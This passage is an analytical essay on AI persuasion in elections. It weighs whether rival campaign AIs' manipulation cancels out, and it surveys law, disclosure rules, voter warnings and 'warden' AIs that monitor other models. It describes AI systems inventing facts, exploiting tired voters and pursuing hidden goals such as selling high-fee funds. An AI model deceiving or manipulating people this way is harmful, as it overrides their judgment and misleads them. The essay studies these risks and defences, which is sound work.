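Even equally strong persuaders can shrink a lead, but suppose the same candidate still wins. Whether the second premise is true then depends on what "without manipulation" means. Say Adams would beat Baker by 520,000 votes to 480,000 if nobody campaigned, but honest argument would convince 30,000 of Adams's supporters that his hospital plan could not work. With honest campaigns, Baker would win by 510,000 to 490,000. If the two systems' tricks cancel each other but drown out the honest argument, Adams wins. He would also have won with no campaign, but an honest campaign is the better standard, because voters lose nothing by changing their minds for good reasons.

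Nobody can say exactly what an honest campaign between Adams and Baker would have looked like, but it would not have included an invented vote on a hospital budget. The political scientist William Riker might have objected that no standard is neutral. In Riker's example, which Noggle describes, the chairman of an aviation club arranged a series of votes so that the club would lease the planes he preferred. Riker saw nothing wrong with this, because different voting procedures would have produced different winners and none was neutral. Noggle answers a similar defence of gerrymandering by pointing out that some ways of drawing districts can be less legitimate than others even if none is uniquely correct. By the same reasoning, inventing a vote can make a campaign less honest even if no standard for campaigns is neutral.

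### Equal ballot-stuffing

The first premise has a more basic problem. Suppose both parties tamper with the ballots instead of manipulating voters, in a state where Adams would have won an honest contest by 40,000 votes.

| What each party does | Votes for Adams | Votes for Baker | Voters whose ballots name a candidate they would not otherwise have chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns honestly | 520,000 | 480,000 | 0 |
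| Adds 50,000 fake ballots | 570,000 | 530,000 | 0 |
| Alters 50,000 of the other side's ballots | 520,000 | 480,000 | 100,000 |
| Tricks 50,000 of the other side's supporters into switching | 520,000 | 480,000 | 100,000 |

Few people would call an election with fake or altered ballots sound, even though Adams wins by 40,000 votes every time. If producing the right winner were enough, a governor could cancel the election and hand the office to whoever led in an accurate poll.

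One problem is that the count stops being evidence of who really won. Once both parties have stuffed the ballot boxes, people can learn the real winner from the totals only if they already know that the numbers of fakes were equal, and Baker's supporters have no reason to believe that. Investigators might be able to find the fake ballots and subtract them. After equal manipulation, they could not subtract the votes won by tricks, because those votes look like any others, and even the voters may not know they were tricked.

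If the two sides' tricks really were equal, the result did not depend on money, reach or access to models, so the election passes the equality test. But an election with equal ballot-stuffing on both sides would also pass, so passing the test is not enough to make an election legitimate.

### Persuasion passes through the voter's mind

A defender of AI campaigns can reply that the comparison is unfair because a party that alters a ballot never involves the voter, whereas the nurse hears what Adams's system tells her and thinks about it. She can look up the bill, ask a colleague and change her mind before election day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation describes a related argument by the philosopher Sarah Buss, who says that manipulators do not take away their targets' ability to choose and usually rely on it. She concludes that the wrong of manipulation has relatively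 little to do with autonomy.

This difference makes manipulation less bad than altering ballots, but how much less depends on whether the voter is likely to reconsider. People seldom re-examine a claim they have no reason to doubt, and participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues hardly noticed false claims. Even if the nurse discovers in January that the bill never existed, she cannot take back her November vote.

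Another philosopher, Massimo Renzo, agrees that manipulators rely on their victims' reasoning and thinks this is what makes manipulation wrong. When Adams's system invents a vote by Baker against a hospital budget, the lie works on the nurse only because she reasons well, since such a vote really would count against Baker. The system has used her good judgment for Adams's purposes.

The political theorist James Fishkin, whom Noggle quotes, holds that a message manipulates someone if it changes her views in a way she would not accept if she thought about it under good conditions. On this definition, the campaign is excused only if her change of mind would survive reconsideration, not merely because she had the opportunity to reconsider. A change based on a real budget vote might survive, but one based on an invented vote would not.

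The fact that nobody votes free of irrational influences does not by itself justify adding two more, even if they cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", small interventions meant to steer people towards better choices. Passengers on a crowded subway train cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a job applicant to shove a rival out of the door so that he misses his interview. Similarly, two people who shove the same passenger from opposite sides have both shoved her, even if she stays where she was.

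### What a second manipulator does to the same voter

Whether Baker's system can repair what Adams's system did to the nurse depends on what was wrong with it, and philosophers disagree about that.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. Friends who parade martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink are tempting her openly, and the choice remains hers even if it is a bad one. They manipulate her if they secretly arrange for her to see articles about the calories in alcohol, even though she then makes a better choice. Susser and colleagues argue that once people notice an influence, they treat it as one more thing to weigh when deciding.

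Suppose Adams's system writes to the nurse at the end of her night shifts, when she is easiest to alarm. If Baker's system tells her this, the influence is no longer hidden, and on this account the wrong ends. But Baker's system could instead say nothing and time its own message to arrive just after she pays her mortgage. The nurse would then be under two hidden influences. She might vote as she would have anyway, but she would not fully understand why.

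The nurse needs to know how the systems are influencing her, not just that both campaigns use AI. Even that might not protect her. In the experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference to its effect. If Adams's system told the nurse that it was writing because she was exhausted, and still persuaded her, the influence would no longer be hidden, but the system would still seem to be taking advantage of her.

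Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting three levers inside another person: belief, desire and emotion. At their ideal settings, beliefs are true and people attend to the relevant ones, desires follow what people think they have reason to do, and emotions fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from what the manipulator considers its ideal setting. Moving it towards that setting is a kind of counselling, even when done by appealing to emotion.

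Suppose the nurse correctly believes that her ward has a 10% risk of closing whoever wins. Adams's system frightens her into thinking that the risk under Baker is 40%. Baker's system could repair the damage by calming her down and bringing her estimate back to 10%. But it could instead convince her that the risk under Adams is also 40%. The two risks would then seem equal again, so she would vote as she would have without either system. She would still fail the truth test, because she would now hold two false beliefs instead of one, and they might even lead her to leave a secure job.

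Noggle's definition depends on the manipulator's intentions, which makes it awkward to apply to AI. Perhaps nobody on Adams's staff wanted to mislead the nurse, and the system only sent whichever reply seemed most likely to win her vote. Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, avoids this problem by defining manipulation as negligent influence. On his account, manipulators do not choose their methods to help the other person see reasons. That describes a system tuned only to win votes, whatever its owners intend. If both campaigns use such systems, both are negligent, and one campaign's negligence does not make up for the other's.

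In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) counts influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. One of his examples is a campaign advertisement that sets accurate quotations from an opponent to frightening music and takes them out of context to make the opponent look ridiculous and scary.

On Sunstein's account, a second manipulator could help by accident. If the two systems frighten the nurse about opposite things, she may notice the conflict and start to think. Sniderman and Theriault's framing experiments suggest that this can happen, since people who heard opposing messages were more likely to choose the position that fitted their general outlook. But she may also get tired of both systems, ignore them and vote the way her parents did. In that case Baker's system hasn't repeated the wrong, because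 neither campaign is steering her any longer, but it hasn't repaired it either, because she has stopped judging the candidates.

### What a rival can repair, and what it has no reason to

Mill would have said that a rival does more than repair damage. In *On Liberty*, he argued that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. On his view, the nurse needs an opponent of Adams to judge Adams at all. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025) describes a similar ideal, in which voters and policymakers follow the "unforced force of the better argument". This ideal works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions, and a single campaign has no reason to provide that.

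Some tricks stop working as soon as a rival answers them. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment, so he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it rather than that 90% do. Adams's system could say that his plan keeps nine in ten rural hospitals open, and Baker's could say that it closes one in ten. If the nurse hears both, she can see that they are the same figure and ask herself whether it is acceptable, even if neither system is fair.

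A skilled rival might also discourage tricks by making exposure likely. This is the best argument for balanced competition on the independence test. It makes two opposing persuaders look much safer than one, because an unopposed superhuman persuader could keep its methods secret for as long as its owner wished.

But a rival has to gain something from exposing a trick. Suppose that writing to people when they are tired wins each campaign 10,000 votes. If Baker's system warns voters about the practice, they become wary of both campaigns, and each loses those 10,000 votes. Baker gains nothing, and his system has used conversations in which it could have discussed hospitals. The warning helps Baker only if the trick was helping Adams more than it helped him. So neither side has a reason to expose a trick that helps both equally, which is the kind that cancels in the count.

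Baker could accuse Adams and hope nobody asked about his own messages. Adams would probably answer with the same accusation, and voters would learn about both campaigns. But if both sides expect this, both may say nothing, just as neither wants to mention a tax rise both are planning. It is uncertain whether real campaigns would hold back in this way, because politicians do accuse each other of things they do themselves, and a campaign that is behind may take the risk.

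Campaigns may not know which tricks they are using. Jones and Bergen suggest that a model trained on people's reactions could learn to persuade in ways its operators cannot understand, by exploiting weaknesses in how people guard against being misled. Adams's staff could not disclose such a technique because they could not describe it. Baker's system might detect it, but perhaps only because it had learned the same technique, in which case Baker's side would have little reason to reveal it.

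### When both systems tell only the truth

The hardest case involves no such tricks. Suppose both campaigns forbid their systems to lie, to hide whom they work for, or to write to anyone who is tired. Each system states only facts that are good reasons to vote for its candidate. But each can choose from hundreds of such facts, and it predicts better than any human which six will win over this nurse.

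One view is that this is rational persuasion and respects her. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, and here all six facts do. Everyone who argues has to select facts, because nobody can say everything. A good teacher picks examples that a particular student will understand, and nobody would object to a better teacher picking better ones. On this view, superhuman skill only makes the system a better advocate. The political theorist Nathanial Klemp, whom Noggle cites, places "strategic persuasion" between ideal deliberation and manipulation, and thinks it has a legitimate though less desirable role in politics.

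Gorin argues that a person can manipulate others even by giving them good reasons. In his example, a presidential candidate named Green cares only about global warming but knows she cannot win on that issue. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues well for them, wins the election and then aggressively pursues her climate policy, which most of her voters oppose. Even if the popular policies were also the right ones, so that her voters had good reasons and reasoned well, Gorin thinks she manipulated them, because she chose her positions only to win votes.

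The example is persuasive, but Green also concealed what she meant to do in office, and that may be why her conduct seems manipulative. Gorin's other example also involves a secret plan, in which someone gives a friend sound advice for two months to prepare her to believe a lie that he never gets to tell. By contrast, Adams's system openly works for Adams, so the nurse knows what it is trying to get her to do.

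Noggle also discusses a stricter standard from the political theorist Keith Dowding, under which persuasion is free of manipulation if the persuader offers only reasons he himself accepts and argues in order to find the truth or reach agreement. A model used by both campaigns argues for Adams with one voter and for Baker with the next, so it can hardly accept all the reasons it gives as decisive. But human barristers would fail this standard too, and an advocate who fails it is not necessarily a manipulator, because the standard gives only a sufficient condition for avoiding manipulation.

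The case against the truthful systems is stronger if it rests on their effect on the nurse's judgment. Suppose one set of six true facts would lead her to vote for Adams, another would lead her to vote for Baker, and both would survive her scrutiny. If she talks to only one system, her vote depends on which one it is. She would reject a weak argument, so the system never offers her one. She feels that she is deciding, although her decision was predictable once the system chose its facts. Her assessment of those facts would then never stop the system from getting her vote.

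This objection assumes a system that can find a winning set of facts for nearly any voter on either side, which is superhuman persuasion in the extreme sense. Current evidence concerns only the modest sense. Argyle judged in 2025 that AI was effective but not extraordinarily persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that it is more persuasive than expert humans, but such a system can still fail to persuade many of the people it talks to. When it fails, the voter's own judgment still has some influence on the decision.

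A truthful opponent also helps. Once the nurse has heard both sets of facts, she has to weigh twelve true facts against each other, so neither system has settled the matter alone. However, the facts most likely to move her may not be the ones that matter most. Suppose both systems discover that she reacts most strongly to news about mortgage rates, over which a governor has little influence. Both might then talk to her about mortgage rates and never mention the hospitals, even though each is truthful and answers the other completely.

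On Noggle's account, this is manipulation if the campaigns know that mortgage rates are a side issue. He points out that a distraction can consist of true facts, and that a flood of irrelevant information can crowd out what is relevant. Sunstein similarly says that an accurate label can be manipulative if it fixes people's attention on one of a product's many features. Each campaign's system corrects the nurse's view of the opposing candidate, but neither corrects her view of what the election is about. Both systems have pushed that view in the same direction, so their effects on it do not cancel.

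It therefore makes more sense to apply the independence test by asking whether the nurse would stand by her decision if she knew how the systems had chosen their facts. Checking whether each statement is true cannot settle it. Sunstein says that people who discover they have been manipulated often feel justifiably betrayed. If she learned that the systems had picked mortgage rates because of how she reacts to them, and still wanted to vote on mortgage rates, the vote would be her own. It would be much harder to call it her own if she wished she had thought about the hospitals, even though everything she had heard was true.

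### Wrongs to voters and damage to the result

When tricks cancel only across the electorate, 100,000 people still vote for a candidate they would not otherwise have chosen. This doesn't show in the total, but every one of those votes fails the independence test. Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues for a moral right against manipulation and describes some manipulation as a form of theft. If one thief robs the nurse and another robs her neighbour of the same amount, both have still lost money. Likewise, the nurse has a complaint against the campaign that tricked her, whoever wins the election.

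When tricks cancel within one voter's mind, she votes as she would have anyway, so it is harder to say what she has lost. The philosopher Sophie Gibert, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some independent right. The nurse could appeal to a right not to be lied to if both systems invented bills. But if both told the truth and steered her towards mortgage rates, she would have trouble naming a right they had violated, though she might reasonably feel that they had wasted her vote.

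Equal tricks do much less damage to the collective result than one-sided tricks would. If the winner is the candidate whom honest campaigns would have elected, the state gets the government its voters had reason to choose. But Baker's supporters are also supposed to accept defeat because more of their fellow citizens judged differently, and that reason is weaker if tricks decided a tenth of the votes. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly argues that when AI manufactures agreement through persuasion, people miss the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and helps to make it binding.

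Some damage would grow with every trick, whichever side used it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people may react to AI that can argue for anything by becoming more stubborn and more sceptical of all arguments. This could happen even if the AI never changed anyone's political views, and people would then lose much of the help that AI could give them in reasoning. Adams's and Baker's systems would both make the nurse more stubborn and sceptical. By election day she might be unmoved by either campaign, and might also disregard a sound warning that her hospital was about to close.

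## Can the competition be kept balanced, and by whom?

Adams's and Baker's systems were assumed to be equal wherever the example required it. In a real election, someone would have to make them equal, and nobody was responsible for doing that in the American midterms of November 2026.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

When campaigns text voters with AI, a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over once the voter replies, according to Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Convos, which sells such a system, advises campaigns to introduce themselves in one sentence and then ask a question. Its AI answers within 30 seconds, in any language. Convos worked for ten campaigns in 2025 and about fifty by July 2026. These systems also record what each voter wants, and campaigns use these records to plan later messages.

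In Wisconsin's Supreme Court election that spring, a group aligned with the Democrats hired Convos to message more than a million voters in support of Chris Taylor. The messages led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, Deseret News (2026) reports, or about one for every hundred voters messaged. Taylor won by a large margin, so the conversations probably didn't decide the result.

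The two parties did not use AI equally. In a survey of political consultants cited in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), 64% of Republicans used AI daily, compared with 49% of Democrats. Some Republican campaigns were testing advertisements on simulated voters. The Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini, which worked well with its existing tools. Secrecy also makes it hard for campaigns to match their rivals' use of AI. Marty Santalucia, whose firm sells AI texting, told Javaid that campaigns didn't want to share their "secret sauce" and that nobody knew how the public would react.

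Candidates also try to influence the chatbots that voters consult. About half of American adults used chatbots in 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that the chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (Marketplace, 2026) describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots seemed to have no information about his election. He posted a profile on the election website Ballotpedia and got profiles for his opponents too, so that the site would list the election.

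In *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) analysed the sources that four versions of GPT and Grok cited when asked which party to vote for in Japan's 2026 general election. Self-published sites, such as the parties' own, accounted for 25% to 44% of the citations, and independent institutions, such as government agencies, accounted for 1% to 3%.

Zhang and Xiao also had an AI rewrite web pages to promote a particular candidate or party. Answers based on the rewritten pages often gave that candidate or party more space. Clearer organisation and stronger argument helped more than added evidence. The researchers counted unfavourable mentions as well as favourable ones, so more space would not necessarily mean more votes. But rewriting a web page is cheap and can help a campaign reach voters who would never answer a text message.

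### The company that supplies both sides

Even if Adams and Baker buy the same model at the same price, its supplier could tilt the contest by choosing what the model will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues warn.

An outright refusal would be easy to notice. If Baker's plan closed two rural hospitals and the model refused to defend any closure, his staff would find out on the first day and look for another supplier. They might never notice if the model argued slightly less well for Baker than for Adams. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, admitting uncertainty was associated with less persuasion. A model that added a few more qualifications to Baker's arguments than to Adams's might therefore lose Baker votes, even if each qualification was fair.

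This can happen even if the supplier does not intend it. Carro and colleagues found that models argued better for positions that matched their own opinions, and training can give a model opinions that nobody chose. To find the difference, Baker would have to compare his system's conversations with those of Adams's system, which he never sees.

Suppliers' rules can also determine who may campaign with AI. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning with its products. A month earlier, Anthropic had relaxed a similar ban, permitting more political content but still forbidding deception and the targeting of voters. A ban would keep campaigns equal if they all obeyed it, but suppliers cannot enforce their policies on a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers. A ban may therefore hold back only the campaigns that obey it.

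Some companies test their models for political even-handedness. Anthropic published a method in November 2025 that compares a model's answers to matching requests from opposite political sides. This can reveal refusals and half-hearted arguments, but equal help may not have equal effects, as the election experiments by Lin and colleagues showed. If Adams's system gains more votes than Baker's, the model may be biased or Adams may have the better case. To tell which, an auditor would need to know how persuasive each case ought to be, which is close to knowing who ought to win.

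### What the law can equalise

American law leaves little room for equalising campaigns. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed limits on what people may give to candidates but struck down limits on what candidates may spend. It held that letting the government restrict some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others is "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

Arizona tried to equalise campaigns by funding more speech. Candidates who accepted public funding received an initial grant, and more money if a privately funded opponent and the groups supporting that opponent together spent above a set amount. In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011), the Court struck this down by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the law penalised privately funded candidates because their extra spending could bring money to a rival. The dissenters replied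 that the law silenced nobody and gave voters more to hear. The decision would be an obstacle to a similar scheme for AI, in which Baker would receive money for more conversations whenever Adams bought more.

The most recent ruling, the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), went further in the same direction. By six votes to three, the Court struck down limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its candidates for federal office. For Senate candidates in 2026, those limits ranged from $130,600 to $4,071,800, depending on the state. The majority repeated that Congress may not restrict spending "to level the electoral playing field". It accepted only the prevention of corruption, in the narrow sense of exchanging money for official acts, as a legitimate reason to restrict campaign money.

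Justice Elena Kagan's dissent was concerned with bribery and did not defend equality either. She argued that donors could now fund candidates through their party, giving up to $500,000 where the direct limit is $7,000, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026).

The ruling lets a rich party pay for its Senate candidate's chatbot and work with the candidate's staff to plan the chatbot's conversations. Outside groups could already pay for such a system independently, as the one in Wisconsin did. The ruling doesn't directly apply to a race for governor like Adams and Baker's, but most states already let parties coordinate with candidates largely as they please.

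Under the equal-opportunities rule, which dates from the early days of radio, an American station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer rivals the same opportunity, except on news programmes. A similar rule for AI would require a company that served one candidate to serve rivals on the same terms. It would not ensure that they could afford the service or that the model argued equally well for them. The rule might also fail in court. Judges have accepted special duties for broadcasters partly because they use scarce public frequencies, but in 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. An AI company would argue that it is more like a newspaper than a broadcaster.

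Britain permits much more equalising. It caps party spending in the year before a general election at about £34 million for a party contesting every seat in Great Britain. It also bans political advertising on television and radio and gives the larger parties free broadcasts instead. An animal-rights group challenged the ban, which had kept its advertisement off the air. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that the ban protected public debate from rich groups that could buy access to the most powerful media, and noted that the group could still use other media, including the internet.

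That reasoning might apply to AI if private conversations became more influential than television. But the present ban covers only broadcasting, so a British campaign could use AI to text voters. The spending cap does apply to texts, but it will restrain campaigns less as AI improves. If a pound comes to buy twice as much persuasion, a cap that stays at £34 million will allow twice as much.

### Free speech and an equal say

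Critics of equalising have a case that doesn't depend on the American constitution. A spending limit restricts how many people a campaign can talk to and for how long, and the politicians who set it won office under the old rules. If Adams were the sitting governor and Baker an unknown, equal spending might keep Baker unknown. A quota on AI conversations could also stop the nurse from asking Adams's system another question.

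Defenders of limits reply that equal votes are supposed to give people an equal say. The philosopher John Rawls criticised *Buckley* on this ground. He thought that people with similar ability and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing politics, however rich they are. Defenders also argue that attention is limited. If the nurse gives politics half an hour a week and Adams's system fills it, she will not hear Baker, even though nobody has censored him. That effect is hard to fit into a doctrine that treats every restriction as a loss of speech and every addition as a gain.

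The attention argument supports limits only where attention is that scarce, and a cap is a crude way of protecting it. Equal public grants avoid much of the conflict because they let a poor candidate speak without restricting a rich one. *Buckley* upheld public funding for presidential candidates who agreed to limit their spending. But a candidate can turn down the grant and outspend everyone who took it, so under American law grants can raise what the poorest candidates have to spend without closing the gap between them and the richest.

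### Money, computing power, conversations or models

Even a legislature free to equalise anything would have to decide what to equalise.

| What the rule equalises | What could still tip the contest |
|---|---|
| Money | Better data, more volunteers or a better supplier |
| Computing power | Money for attracting voters |
| Number of conversations | Their length and timing, and which voters reply |
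| Quality of the model | Reach, and any skill the model has in arguing for one side |

Giving campaigns equal computing power would do the least to balance the competition, because they have to spend far more on getting someone to start talking than on running the AI. Giving them equal numbers of conversations would come closest to equal reach, but voters decide whom to answer, and a quota would penalize a candidate for being popular if his supporters enjoy talking to his system for an hour.

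A legislature could instead give both campaigns an equal chance to reply. An election authority might host both systems on one website. A voter who asked Adams's system about hospitals would see Baker's answer next to it, and each system could respond to what the other had written. This would restore the shared record that private texting removes, without limiting what either campaign said elsewhere. It resembles Britain's free party broadcasts and would have the same weakness, because the voters who most needed to hear the other side could ignore it.

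All these rules deal with the gap between the campaigns. Even if the campaigns were equal, there would still be a gap between each campaign's AI and the nurse. Measures that narrow this second gap need not take anything away from either candidate.

### Telling voters what the AI is for

California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has similarly required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such a label protects anyone.

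In one study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. A third saw no disclosure, and a third saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. The rest saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim.

| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
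|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Revealing the instructions reduced persuasion by about 6.8 points compared with the label alone, once the researchers adjusted for differences between policies. The label had essentially no effect, probably because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to one, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. A label might matter more in text messages written in a candidate's voice, which voters may think a volunteer sent.

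Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive, and they note that the effect may weaken as people get used to disclosure notices. Participants also had to exchange at least two messages, so the experiment can't measure how many voters would read the disclosure and leave.

People who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted the campaign to face stronger penalties. A campaign therefore has little reason to disclose its instructions voluntarily. If only Adams disclosed his, he might lose half of his AI's effect and some goodwill. If the law required both candidates to disclose, a small advantage in AI effectiveness would matter less. In the switching model, suppose Adams's AI switches 5% of Baker's voters with disclosure, rather than 10% without it. To make up his 4-point deficit, Baker would then need an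 AI 69% more effective than Adams's, rather than 31% more effective.

A disclosure rule relies on campaigns to report their instructions honestly, and a system tuned on voters' reactions may have learned methods that its instructions don't mention. General warnings about AI persuasion don't need the campaigns' cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present only one side. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with an AI, and in the other, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions.

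Taken together, the warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%, or about 2 points, with no significant loss of trust in AI in general. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would take, but this protected them no better than the general warning did. The general warning's effect in that experiment, taken alone, was just short of statistical significance. A school or an election authority could give such a warning without knowing anything about either campaign's system. However, participants heard it right before the conversation, and it might do less if people had heard it months earlier.

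These results seem to conflict with the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, where a warning made no clear difference. This may be because the evidence against most conspiracy theories is strong, while housing policy has reasonable arguments on both sides. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. If people resist one-sided advocacy more than strong evidence, a warning would make AI persuasion depend more on the truth. But neither warning study compared accurate with inaccurate messages, so warnings may simply make people harder to persuade of anything.

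### An AI that interrupts

A warning given before a conversation can't identify which sentence the nurse should doubt. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second AI, a "warden", that reads the conversation as it happens and privately advises the user when it detects manipulation. The warden can't block anything, so the user still decides.

The 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose between job candidates, picked an investment fund, selected a business strategy and decided how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the decisions, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator, which suggests that a voter might not need an AI as strong as the ones campaigns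 use.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in 14 scenarios, including voting, with AI models in place of the users. Wardens reduced the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. However, none of the decisions people made was about voting, and for each one the researchers knew in advance which answer was better.

The warden also interfered with honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, people made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden than without. In the hiring task, the warden often wrongly flagged discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user, and its protective effect was too small to distinguish from chance. This is worrying for elections, where voters also choose among candidates. Nearly everything Adams's system tells the nurse is meant to steer her, so a warden that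 flagged all steering would raise objections almost constantly, while one that flagged only lies would miss the six well-chosen truths.

Still, unlike Baker's system, a warden could read what Adams's system told the nurse in private, look up the bill number and tell her that the bill didn't exist. It would work for her rather than for Baker, so it would have no motive to attack Adams's true claims as well.

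### When rival AIs serve the same person

The nurse might not need protection if competition between the systems already worked in her favour. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* proves that several AIs with the wrong goals can together serve a person as well as one AI with exactly the right goals. The main condition is that some weighted sum of the AIs' interests, perhaps plus a constant, matches the person's own.

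Its example is a doctor who consults AIs supplied by rival drug companies. Each AI's objective combines the patient's recovery with sales of its company's drug. A sale for one company is a lost sale for its rivals, so averaging the AIs' objectives cancels the commercial parts and leaves only the patient's recovery.

The proof of the first theorem takes three steps.

1. Suppose any one of the AIs could tell the doctor everything she needs to choose the best drug. She would then choose that drug whichever AI had told her.
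2. In equilibrium, no AI can gain by switching to full disclosure. Each is therefore at least as well off as it would be if the doctor chose the best drug.
3. Add up the AIs' interests with the weights that reproduce the doctor's. The sum must also be at least as high as it would be under full disclosure, so the doctor does at least as well.

If the weighted sum only approximates her interests, with an error of at most ε, she loses at most 2ε.

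To apply this to Adams and Baker, suppose the nurse gets a payoff of 1 if she votes for the candidate who is better for her and 0 otherwise. Each party puts a weight of 0.9 on winning her vote and 0.1 on her making the right choice.

| The nurse's vote | Adams's party | Baker's party | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, who is better | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Adams, who is worse | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
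| Baker, who is better | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Baker, who is worse | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The average is always higher when she chooses well, whoever gets her vote. Multiplying it by 10 and subtracting 4.5 gives her own payoffs of 1 and 0, so the condition holds and the theorem guarantees her the best choice. A weight of 0.01 would also work. In theory, two almost entirely selfish parties are enough if their selfish aims are exactly opposed.

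If the parties care only about winning, the average is 0.5 in every row, and no choice of weights can make it show which candidate is better. The error is at least one half, so the theorem guarantees only that the nurse loses no more than 1, the most she could lose. The result therefore depends on whether campaigns care at all about the voter choosing well by her own standard. Adams's staff may sincerely want what is best for her and still be sure that this means Adams, whatever the facts about the hospitals.

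The condition can fail in elections for two other reasons. If the nurse might vote for a minor candidate, both parties have an interest in preventing it, and competition between them doesn't cancel that shared interest. Her values can also lie outside the range between the parties' values. Suppose Adams's party gives waiting lists a weight of 0.2 against taxes, and Baker's gives them 0.6. A voter who gives them 0.4 is halfway between the parties, but no average of the two matches the interests of a nurse who gives them 0.8.

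Competition might still inform the voter when this theorem fails, because Ravindran and Cui's theorem covers opponents who care only about winning. But *Emergent Alignment via Competition* points out that their condition can hold only if the audience has a different best choice for every possible state of the world. The simplified example fit, because it had only two states, one in which Adams was better and one in which Baker was. A real election has two main candidates but many more possible states, so Ravindran and Cui's theorem doesn't strictly apply either.

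The newer theorem also assumes that the nurse knows how each AI behaves and that she responds in the best possible way. She might, for instance, show each system's answer to the other and ask for criticism, but the tired nurse on her phone does much less.

### Who supplies the voter's own AI?

The nurse could hand this work to an AI of her own, which would question both campaigns' systems and report back. But that AI would also be a persuader, and possibly the strongest of the three, because she would trust it. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, participants who used a warden rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average after a few short conversations. If a warden interrupted Adams's system slightly more often than Baker's, it could move votes across the whole state, even though each interruption might look reasonable.

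The company that supplies this adviser may also supply the campaigns. In the warden experiment, Google made both the manipulator and the warden. Campaigns can also influence the adviser if it relies on web pages they write, as the chatbots in the Japanese study did. The nurse could use a second AI to check the first, but a company would have to supply that one too.

Competition between suppliers offers some protection. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* also considers a user who tries several AIs and then relies only on the one that serves her best. If her interests lie within the range of the suppliers' interests, their competition to be chosen gives her nearly as good a result as a perfectly loyal AI would. This condition is more likely to hold in a market with many suppliers than in a contest between two parties. The paper also compared people's answers to opinion polls with those of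 language models. On a wide range of questions, a weighted mix of the models matched a person better than any single model did.

However, the user must be able to tell which AI has served her best. A doctor can compare how patients recover, but the nurse votes for a governor only once every few years and never sees how the loser would have governed. She could rely on a biased adviser for decades without finding out. She can check it on smaller matters, such as whether a bill exists or what a hospital budget contained. An adviser that often got these wrong would lose her trust, but one that got them all right could still be biased in which facts it mentions.

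Because weak wardens gave useful protection, small companies, newspapers or charities might be able to offer wardens built on open models. The nurse could then use advisers from two suppliers with different interests and look closely only where they disagreed. That would take much less time than checking every claim, but she would miss any mistake or bias they shared.
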